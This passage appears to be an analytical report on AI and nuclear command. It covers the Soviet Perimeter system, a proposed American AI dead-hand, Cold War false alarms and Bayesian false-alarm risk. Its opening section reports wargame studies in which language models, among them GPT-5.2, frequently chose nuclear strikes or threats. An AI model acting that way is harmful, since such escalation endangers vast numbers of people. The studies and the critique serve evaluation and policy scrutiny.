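| Touchent | One move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Chose no all-out war, but reached a limited nuclear strike or above in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

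How often a language model uses nuclear weapons in a simulation is hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the game. GPT-5.2 launches when a launch wins without penalty. Payne had earlier found, in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), that models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions about English-language diplomatic scenarios. He suggested that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead models to act responsibly. His later tournament was full of such words and still produced frequent nuclear strikes, so vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation.

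Studies repeatedly find that models differ greatly from one another and that the same model's choices change with details of the prompt or scenario. Rivera, Lamparth, Payne, Jensen and Touchent all found at least one of these, using games, single questions and different generations of models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also describes wargame research as often finding both frequent escalation and wide variation between models. A third finding has narrower support. In both Payne's tournament and Jensen's benchmark, models threatened nuclear attack much more readily than they chose its most severe form.

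The absolute rates are much less certain. People might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game where nobody dies, so humans would have to play the same games to show whether the models are unusually aggressive. The models change quickly. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, and within weeks of his paper Touchent was testing Sonnet 4.6. A military system would add its own instructions, documents and tools to a model, and any of these could change its answers, so Jensen and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system.

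These studies also do not measure how people respond to the advice. An officer might dismiss a reckless recommendation at once, or accept a nuclear threat as one reasonable option because the software had listed it. Research on automation bias suggests that either could happen. An experiment could give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, under a real time limit, and compare their decisions.

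## How automatic nuclear retaliation would work

A dead-hand system is meant to launch a nuclear counterattack when no leader is able to decide. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, which Russia has said it still operates. Perimeter can act only after nuclear explosions on Russian soil. In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence proposed that the United States use AI to build a system that could launch on a warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in the air.

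### How Perimeter works

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter, told Daily Kos (2009) that the fear grew while NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet nuclear command was highly centralised, so the deaths of a few people in Moscow could have left the surviving missiles without orders.

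*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference work on Russian forces, describes the ordinary launch procedure. Satellites and radars detect an attack, the warning system sends a "missile attack" signal, and the supreme commander consults the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff and decides how to respond. The equipment does not accept a launch order without that signal, so a leader who wanted to strike first would need other people to generate it by hand. This makes it harder for him to start a war alone.

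Perimeter is a reserve for when this chain breaks. According to the chapter, retaliation without a direct order from the supreme commander works like this:

1. During a crisis, the supreme commander authorises it in advance.
2. Sensors detect the seismic shock and other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. The equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
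4. The central command centre or a reserve one may then launch, using its own codes.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters, fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes.

Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Relay stations would probably pass the order on to submarines and bombers.

According to a Wired account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter would shut down if the links to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack. The assumption was that someone was still alive to give the order. If the links were dead, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

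A leader can activate Perimeter before he knows whether an attack is real. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Soviet veterans told Wired that this was its main purpose. A leader with an ambiguous warning and ten minutes to decide might launch for fear of losing the chance. With Perimeter on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow even if an attack killed him.

### Whether a person must launch the rockets

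The Soviets considered a version of Perimeter that needed nobody in the bunker. In the original plan, the supreme commander would have switched the system on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless he sent a stop order within a set time. This would have let him cancel the launch if the warning proved false, but still have launched the missiles if he was dead. According to the chapter, planners rejected this version partly because the stop order might fail, and by all indications never deployed it.

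Other accounts also describe people in the bunker. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) mentions three officers. Murray's *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, which draws on Hoffman's book, describes a small group of lower-ranking duty officers.

The most direct evidence that Perimeter was fully automatic comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records a December 1992 interview in which he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was switched off and that leaders would activate it only in a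 crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's own advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

According to The Independent, Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, concluded from interviews with Russian scientists that sensors would automatically launch Perimeter's command rockets once the Kremlin had activated the system. He also described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence monitored a command rocket and, 40 minutes later or earlier, an SS-18 missile fired by remote control. The test suggests that the Soviets could launch missiles through Perimeter, but it does not show what would have launched the command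 rocket.

The version with duty officers is more likely. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and the chapter gives a sensible reason for the rejection. Korobushin may have been describing the design instead of what the Soviets deployed, and the record of his interview is a summary from notes, which could have left out a qualification. But many of the accounts rely on the same few insiders, so they are weaker evidence than independent accounts would be. The chapter also warns that almost no information about Russian nuclear command is public.

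A duty officer would also have little information against which to check the system. He would know that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow was not communicating, but Perimeter would already have detected both. His main advantage over an automatic trigger is that he could wait or refuse to launch.

### What is known about Perimeter today

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, according to *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher and former air force officer, also cites the defence ministry's website, which dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, who was chief of staff of the missile forces in the 1990s, said that Russia had modernised Perimeter, according to an Interfax report translated in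 *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*.

These statements are good evidence that Russia kept the system, but they do not show how it works now or whether a person must still act. Ryabikhin repeats a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that the central component uses artificial intelligence software. Even if the claim is true, the software might only combine sensor readings.

### The American proposal

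Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force personnel, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in 2019. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time in which the United States could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces, and that a president might soon have six minutes or less. They suggested that the president could choose responses to different attacks in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct that response.

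Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative in the article than in its title. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI had failed many times, and that it was perhaps best suited to helping people. They said they mainly wanted planners to address the shortage of time, whichever remedy the planners chose.

Five years later, they set out a fuller design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the president would work through a comprehensive set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Programmers would enter those choices into the system. Several algorithms of different design would assess each kind of sensor data, such as the heat of a missile launch, and the system would pass on the result only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would have to step in.

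The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warnings faster and show the president the response closest to the one he had chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch on its own. The president could switch from manual to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so.

Lowther and McGiffin took this structure from software for autonomous naval vessels, in which AI interprets sensor data but planners make the top-level decisions beforehand. They also cited a precedent for weapons that work without their crews. Early B-52 bombers carried a device that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. But those bombers would already have been on an attack, whereas the proposed system would start the retaliation.

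### One attack in two modes

Suppose that, during a crisis, a submarine fires six missiles at Washington and two American bomber bases. The missiles will arrive in 15 minutes. At his peacetime conference, the president chose to answer this kind of attack by striking the enemy's remaining missile bases.

In manual mode, satellites detect the launches within about a minute, and the algorithms classify them as real. Radars pick up the missiles a few minutes later. The president joins an emergency call, and the screen shows the response he chose in peacetime. He can accept it, pick another or wait. He has perhaps eight minutes to decide if he wants the order to go out before Washington is hit.

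In automatic mode, the process is the same until the algorithms agree. The software then finds the closest scenario and authorises the strike, perhaps ten minutes before the first explosion. The president made his last decision when he switched on automatic mode, possibly days earlier, and nobody needs to consult him before the strike, even though he is alive and reachable.

The version of Perimeter with duty officers would do nothing during those 15 minutes. If the explosions then destroyed the capital and cut all contact with the leaders, the officers in the bunker could launch.

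| | Manual mode | Automatic mode | Perimeter with duty officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Warning of an attack | Warning of an attack | Nuclear explosions and lost contact |
| Last human decision | President, during the attack | President, before the attack | Duty officers, after the explosions |
| Response | Any the president orders | Closest pre-selected option | Launch of the surviving missiles |
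| If the warning is false but all algorithms accept it | President may refuse | Missiles launch | No launch, because nothing has exploded |

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their system would be far more than a "dead man" switch because it would assess the incoming threat and choose a suitable response. Their later article says Perimeter treats lost contact as proof of an American strike and then launches. This description omits Perimeter's sensors and duty officers, two of its main safeguards against error.

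The automatic mode would act whether or not the president could, so "dead hand" is a misleading name for it. Its purpose is speed, so it would not wait for a nuclear explosion, the best evidence of a nuclear attack. Giving up that evidence is a serious loss because satellites and radars have given false warnings.

The two modes are also poorly suited to the problem Lowther and McGiffin began with, a surprise attack that leaves no time to respond. If the president switches the system to automatic only in a crisis, it will be in manual mode during a surprise attack at any other time. To cover that case, the president would have to leave it on automatic permanently, and a software error on an ordinary day could then start a nuclear war.

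### How much time a president has

Leaders have only the part of a missile's flight time that isn't needed to detect and confirm the attack, transmit the order and launch. According to Korobushin, Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviets did not treat an attack as confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the Soviet missiles needed 60 seconds to be ready. By his account, Soviet leaders therefore had a little under 13 minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin's later article puts the US president's time at less than 10 minutes.

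The 2019 article uses the figure of six minutes in two ways. A RAND engineer gave it as the time from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound. The article later gives it as the most time a president may have to decide. Both cannot be true of the same attack. If the missile arrives in six minutes, and the sensors need two minutes to confirm it and the forces need two more to receive and carry out an order, the president has two minutes to decide.

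A missile flying at five times the speed of sound (about 1.5 kilometres a second at the altitudes such missiles use) would cover roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes. Russia could therefore hit Washington that quickly only from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close to the American coast.

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the claim that Russia's new weapons had changed the situation. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket releases to manoeuvre through the atmosphere, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile. Defenders would therefore have more time, even if they could not tell exactly where it would land. He accepts that cruise missiles off the American coast are a real threat, but one that has existed for decades. Lowther and McGiffin do not answer the point about glide vehicles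 in their later article. They put more weight on the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals, which could make an attack larger but would not by itself make it faster.

Faster software also cannot help when sensors miss a missile, because the algorithms then have nothing to assess. The 2019 article is right that stealthy cruise missiles fly low and evade radar, so the first sign of an attack may be the explosion. A system triggered by warning could not work in that case, though a switch like Perimeter still could.

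### Whether submarines already provide an answer

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told Field that the United States could tolerate shorter warning because it could always retaliate after an attack. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, and if they survive, the president does not have to launch before the first missile lands.

Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means there has already been a first one. In their original article, they wrote that relying on a second strike would mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the remaining forces and communications. That is true, but launching earlier would not stop the missiles already on their way, though it might destroy some that the enemy had not yet fired and would save American land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos. A faster response would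 help the people under the first salvo only if the prospect of it prevented the attack.

Supporters of automatic retaliation argue more convincingly that an attack could kill the president and destroy the transmitters, leaving many weapons intact and nobody able to use them. A submarine that survives still needs a valid order to fire, and only the president can authorise one. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, that submerged submarines receive orders by very low frequency radio, including from aircraft that trail long antennas, and that communication with them remains difficult in combat.

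But this is a problem of communication and succession, and a faster decision does little to solve it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, to give the president more hours to decide. He also suggests giving submarines a "letter of last resort". In Britain, the prime minister writes such letters to the captains of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if all communications are lost. Hays notes that there is no public evidence of American submarines carrying anything similar.

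A letter of last resort resembles Lowther and McGiffin's plan in that the leader chooses the response in advance. But a submarine captain opens the letter after a long silence and can look for other evidence that the country has been destroyed. The letter also gives a crew the means to use nuclear weapons without a new order, which has its own risks.

### Whether a president can list the attacks in advance

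The president's peacetime choices are useful only if the real attack resembles one of the scenarios. Suppose the scenarios cover three attackers, five sizes of attack, six sets of targets, and four kinds of weapon, each with and without a conventional war already under way. That makes 720 combinations. At ten minutes each, the president would need 120 hours to consider them all, so in practice he would make one choice for each broad group of scenarios.

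Sorting attacks into broad groups hides differences that could matter a great deal. Ten missiles aimed at a remote airfield might follow an American attack on a similar base, or might come from a commander who had lost contact with his government. The president could want to respond differently in each case, but the sensors would detect the same ten missiles. The proposed software would select the "closest" response, and could take the reason for the attack into account only if someone had found a way to measure it.

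In a related objection, O'Brien argues that to control escalation, a leader needs intelligence about the enemy, reports from his own forces and some idea of the damage at home. In a crisis, however, the enemy will try to feed false data to the sensors, and fighting may destroy satellites and communications. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the software that beat human champions at the board game Go, while noting that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien adds that a Go player, unlike a leader in a nuclear war, can always see where the pieces are.

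Lowther and McGiffin answer that the present arrangement is worse. They write that a president takes no part in the regular nuclear exercises, so he would face his options for the first time under extreme stress, with only minutes to understand them. They accept that a president may be unwilling to choose responses in advance, but think nobody can know until a president tries.

This is a strong argument for the peacetime conference but not for the automatic mode, because a president could rehearse 50 attacks, record his preferences and still decide for himself during a real one. American planners already prepare many strike options, as Hays describes, and can adapt them during a crisis. The major change in Lowther and McGiffin's plan is that software, instead of the president, would choose among them.

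### Whether agreement between algorithms is independent

Lowther and McGiffin compare their algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but no error passes through the whole stack if the holes are in different places. They point out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 without a nuclear detonation, because designers built in redundant safety features. The comparison is weak because those features had to keep a weapon from exploding by accident, while the algorithms would have to judge whether an attack was real.

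The safety of the stack depends on whether the algorithms make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose three of them each mistake 1 per cent of ambiguous events for an attack. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one such event in a million. But if a tenth of each algorithm's errors come from a shared cause that misleads all three, they will all be wrong about roughly one in 1,000.

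Warning algorithms of different design may still make the same error if they receive data from the same damaged satellite or learn from the same simulations. Horowitz told Field that no country has launched nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train the algorithms on simulated attacks. If the simulations all leave out a rare natural effect, every algorithm may misread it.

Lowther and McGiffin write that the current warning system collects plenty of data for training algorithms on narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. This partly answers Horowitz, because a single launch can look much the same in a test and in a war. But the data include no real examples of a large nuclear attack, with decoys, jamming and sensors failing one after another.

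The United States already checks the heat a satellite detects against radar data. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects protect better against false alarms than several programs reading one sensor. The proposal would keep this check and add the algorithms to it. The algorithms could still do harm if officials treated three matching outputs as three independent pieces of evidence.

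Requiring all three algorithms to agree would also delay the response to some real attacks. If each algorithm recognises a real attack 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will recognise only about 86 per cent of them. In the other 14 per cent a person has to step in, which takes the time the system was supposed to save. The article does not specify who that person would be, or what would happen if they were dead. Designers could let the system launch on a majority vote, but that would weaken the protection against false alarms.

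### Whether the president keeps control

Lowther and McGiffin say their design does not give AI decision-making authority, because the president chooses both the responses and the mode. The president would indeed set the general policy, but in automatic mode the software would still decide whether an attack was happening and which kind it was, and those judgements would determine whether missiles were launched. The president would be like an operator who activates an autonomous weapon.

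The president's control would also depend on being able to reverse his decisions. The later article explains how a president might switch to automatic mode, but not how he would cancel a launch already under way or what would happen to his choices if a successor took office during the crisis. The Soviets rejected their automatic version partly because they doubted they could stop it. Land-based missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so a stop order would have to arrive in the minutes or seconds before it.

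O'Brien objects on grounds of responsibility, quoting an IBM training document from the 1970s that said a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president would be accountable for switching the system on. That reply holds if the system does what he intended. If it misreads a sensor and launches, he is responsible for having trusted it, but nobody decided to attack the target country at that moment.

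Manual mode leaves the president much more control, although the system could still influence him. Horowitz warns of automation bias, and Field describes an experiment in which pilots who had said they would want corroboration of an automated engine-fire warning trusted the warning in a simulator. A president with eight minutes might treat the response on the screen as a recommendation from the military and from his own calmer judgment. That may be better than panicking, but it is also a reason for the system to display evidence that no attack is under way as prominently as the suggested response.

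### The authors' own alternatives

The 2019 article considers three ways to deal with shorter warning before it turns to AI.

| Option | What the United States would do | Main drawback its authors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Robust second strike | Build forces that can survive an attack, such as missiles on roads and railways | Many Americans die before the response |
| Preemption | Attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike | Conflicts with American values |
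| Equivalent danger | Put missiles close to adversaries so that they too lose warning time | Could be destabilising, and fails if one power refuses to negotiate |
| AI-based command | Let software detect, choose and direct | AI has many failures |

Preemption would make the problem of false warnings worse. Radar at least tracks something in flight, while intelligence about an enemy's plans may rest on intercepted messages or unusual troop movements. If a president acted on that intelligence when no attack was coming, he would start the war himself.

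Lowther and McGiffin support equivalent danger by citing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they say came about because missiles near each side's territory put both at risk. But such a policy may frighten an adversary into automating its retaliation before it negotiates. The Soviets developed Perimeter in a period when they feared exactly such missiles. An official who took part in Korobushin's interview recalled that the Communist Party's defence department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept somebody on duty every night.

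A robust second strike is the safest of the four options, because a president who receives a doubtful warning can wait to see whether it is true. It would be expensive, since the existing modernisation plan was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and Lowther and McGiffin say a force designed to absorb an attack would need radical changes to that plan. But they assume a large shift to mobile land-based missiles. Submarines already provide much of what they want, and improving the communications and command posts needed to get an order to the submarines is a more limited task.

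### What AI the United States plans to use

Automation in nuclear warning is much older than the dead-hand proposal. In the 1950s the American air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognised the heat of missiles. The United States is now replacing many analogue parts of its nuclear command system with digital ones, which makes it easier to add AI.

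In January 2026 Hays reported that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the points where critical nuclear decisions are made. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human would remain in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress had also adopted a policy statement on human control in its defence act for 2025.

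Most of the uses that Hays describes are for supporting work:

- **Warning.** AI could combine data from satellites and radars and help to distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories among other objects.
- **Advice.** Software could model how an adversary might react to each option, much like a fast wargame.
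- **Communications.** AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and send messages by another route.
- **After an attack.** It could estimate which forces and links had survived.
- **Maintenance.** It could predict when antennas and other equipment will fail.

These are possibilities and early experiments, and Hays does not claim that the nuclear forces already use all of them. Some of the Pentagon programmes he cites are for conventional war, but their technology might later be used in nuclear command.

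He rates predictive maintenance and training simulators as low risk, and a launch without human authorisation as high risk, which would include Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. He also rates AI advice as high risk if officials under time pressure treat it as authoritative, so Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode could be high risk too.

Hays agrees with them that AI could help with the shortage of time, but he would use it to clarify warnings sooner, so that the president and his advisers could spend the minutes saved on a longer discussion with more people. He wants designers to put resilience ahead of speed, and to show leaders the consequences of several options, including diplomatic ones, instead of asking for a yes or no. Some existing safeguards deliberately slow the process, such as the electronic locks that keep a warhead from arming without the right code.

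Requiring a human to approve the launch would not prevent every danger. Hays gives the example of software that reroutes communications around damage and accidentally leaves out a key decision-maker. The president might still give the order, but without hearing from the one adviser who doubted the warning.

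## What false alarms show about automatic launch

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would launch on a warning, so its safety depends on how often warnings are false and whether the software could identify the false ones. Four false alarms, two American and two Russian, provide a partial test. People dismissed all four, usually within minutes.

### The simulated attack of 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet strike. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Another Archive posting gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

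Software for testing NORAD's computers had sent a simulated missile attack to the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the response in a memo to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Some sensor data reached the other command posts directly, and within a minute officers there noticed that it did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight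 minutes, perhaps because it counts the time until NORAD's formal assessment.

It helped that the false alarm happened to come when tension between the two countries was low, which made officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

### The failed chip of 1980

To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

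Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200, and then 2,020 six minutes after the first false reading. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's display began to show missiles after 12 minutes and soon listed 220 as having already landed. NORAD's display, which received its data by another route, stayed clear, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

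Officers quickly suspected an error because the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference.

The fault returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that a software check added after the first alarm had failed to stop the second. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, which is compatible with Brown's account.

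Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that during one of the American alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date may be right, because Brzezinski had heard that 2,200 missiles were coming, which is closer to the number on the screens in June.

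Before these alarms, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, he usually had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before doing so. The military had decided that a computer's message alone did not justify starting an aircraft's engines, let alone launching a missile.

### The satellite alarm of 1983

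On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, according to UPI (2019). Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command post outside Moscow, had about ten minutes to judge the warning and decided it was false. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the warning system's programs, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

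Petrov later said his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the satellites, and that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He was far from certain, and told an interviewer that he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

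In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming missiles to be false, mainly because he expected a real attack to be massive. That reasoning would have misled him during the 1979 false alarm, when American screens showed a massive attack. It could also fail in a real attack, since five missiles might be enough to kill a country's leaders.

The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. By Korobushin's account, the Soviets also waited for radar confirmation, so a report from Petrov should not have been enough for a launch. But Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*). His superiors would then have had to decide what to do next while believing that an attack had begun.

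### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) lists the incident among the serious false alarms. The radars had correctly detected a rocket, but the Russians mistook it for a possible attack. Satellites helped to resolve the false alarm, probably in less than ten minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

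The satellites provided weaker evidence here than in the American cases. Podvig (2002) concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual missiles. If satellites show no launches, that is good evidence against an attack by hundreds of missiles but much weaker evidence against an attack by one.

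### What an automatic system would have done

An automatic system's response to these alarms would have depended on its launch rule. The table compares three possible rules.

| False alarm | Launch if a computer or any one sensor reports missiles | Launch if satellites and radars both detect missiles | Launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1979 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
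| Failed chip, 1980 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch | No launch | No launch |

The second rule works because sunlight on a cloud can look like the heat of a rocket motor but will not produce a radar track. Hart and Goldwater called this cross-check a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American warning system.

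The check for both satellite and radar detections has to use data taken directly from the sensors. In 1979 the false attack was already in the central computer, so a program that checked that computer's output would have found both kinds of detection if the simulation included them. The rule that requires evidence of explosions has the same weakness. In June 1980 the Pentagon's display listed missiles that had already landed, and a system that relied on such messages could have registered a hit on the United States. The system would need instruments that measure explosions directly, as Perimeter has.

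Two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, can also both correctly detect a missile that is not part of an attack. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House document published by the National Security Archive. Officials held an emergency conference, which ended five minutes later when they learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. An automatic system that acted on the first projected path might have launched, though one that waited for an explosion would not have.

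Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from those who decide how to respond. They admitted that the question had received little formal study. The automatic mode would give both jobs to one system, so a mistaken judgement that the country was under attack would lead straight to a response.

### How likely a double alarm is to be real

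Even a good two-sensor check can be wrong, and the rarer attacks are, the more likely it is that a given alarm is false. The same arithmetic applies to finding rare targets in a large population.

As a made-up example, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is 1 in a million. Each of two sensors raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and both always detect a real attack. With only one of these sensors, about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real. If the sensors fail independently, both raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). False double alarms are therefore about as common as attacks, so a double alarm is real about half the time.

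Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack and *d* is the chance of a false double alarm on a day without one:

chance that a double alarm is real = *a* / (*a* + *d* × (1 − *a*))

If a shared fault, such as an error in the computer that receives both sets of data, triggers both alarms on 1 day in 100,000, *d* rises from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million, even though the fault is 100 times rarer than a false alarm from either sensor. A double alarm is then real only about 8 per cent of the time.

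| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false double alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, independent sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| Calm, with a shared fault | 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 in 1,000,000 | about 8% |
| Crisis, same shared fault | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000,000 | about 99% |
| Crisis, shared fault on 1 day in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |

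A third independent sensor would almost eliminate false alarms caused by coincidence, but the shared fault would remain, so the result would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. The same limit applies to Lowther and McGiffin's requirement that several algorithms agree. Finding and removing shared faults would help far more.

### Why a crisis helps less than it seems

If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, a double alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be real, even with the shared fault. This partly supports switching an automatic system on only in a crisis, because a warning is more likely to be real when an attack is more likely, and the system would have fewer days on which to make a mistake.

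But the 99 per cent figure holds only if false alarms stay as rare as in peacetime. In a crisis, both sides may move missiles, disperse bombers and hold exercises, which gives sensors more real activity to misread. An enemy may also jam the sensors or feed them false data. If the shared fault then occurred on 1 day in 1,000, a double alarm would again be real only about half the time.

The chance of attack is also a guess. Suppose officials believe it is 1 in 1,000 but it is really 1 in 100,000. With the original shared fault, a double alarm would be real about 48 per cent of the time, but officials would put the figure at 99 per cent.

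Soviet leaders might have switched on an automatic launch system in 1983 because they feared an attack that never came. Secret documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use an exercise that autumn to hide a first strike. A system that Moscow switched on only in dangerous periods could well have been on during the false satellite alarm that September.

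Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own. If both countries had automatic systems, one country's response to a false alarm could look like an attack to the other.

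### How small daily risks add up

The Bayesian calculation covers a single alarm. The chance of at least one false launch also depends on how long the system is on. If the chance of a false launch on any given day is *d*, the chance of at least one in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If the daily chance of a false launch were 11 in a million, a system that was always on would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of a false launch in a year and an 11 per cent chance in 30 years. If leaders turned it on only during crises, for ten days a year, the 30-year risk would be about 0.3 per cent. But if the daily chance rose to 1 in 1,000 on those ten days, the 30-year risk would be about 26 per cent. Turning the system on only during crises therefore greatly reduces the risk only if false alarms remain rare at those times.

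American officials often had to dismiss possible attacks. They called 78 conferences in 1979 to assess detections that might threaten North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980, besides thousands of routine ones. Between October 1979 and June 1980, they took four cases to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. By the time of Hart and Goldwater's report, they had never called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which would have included the president.

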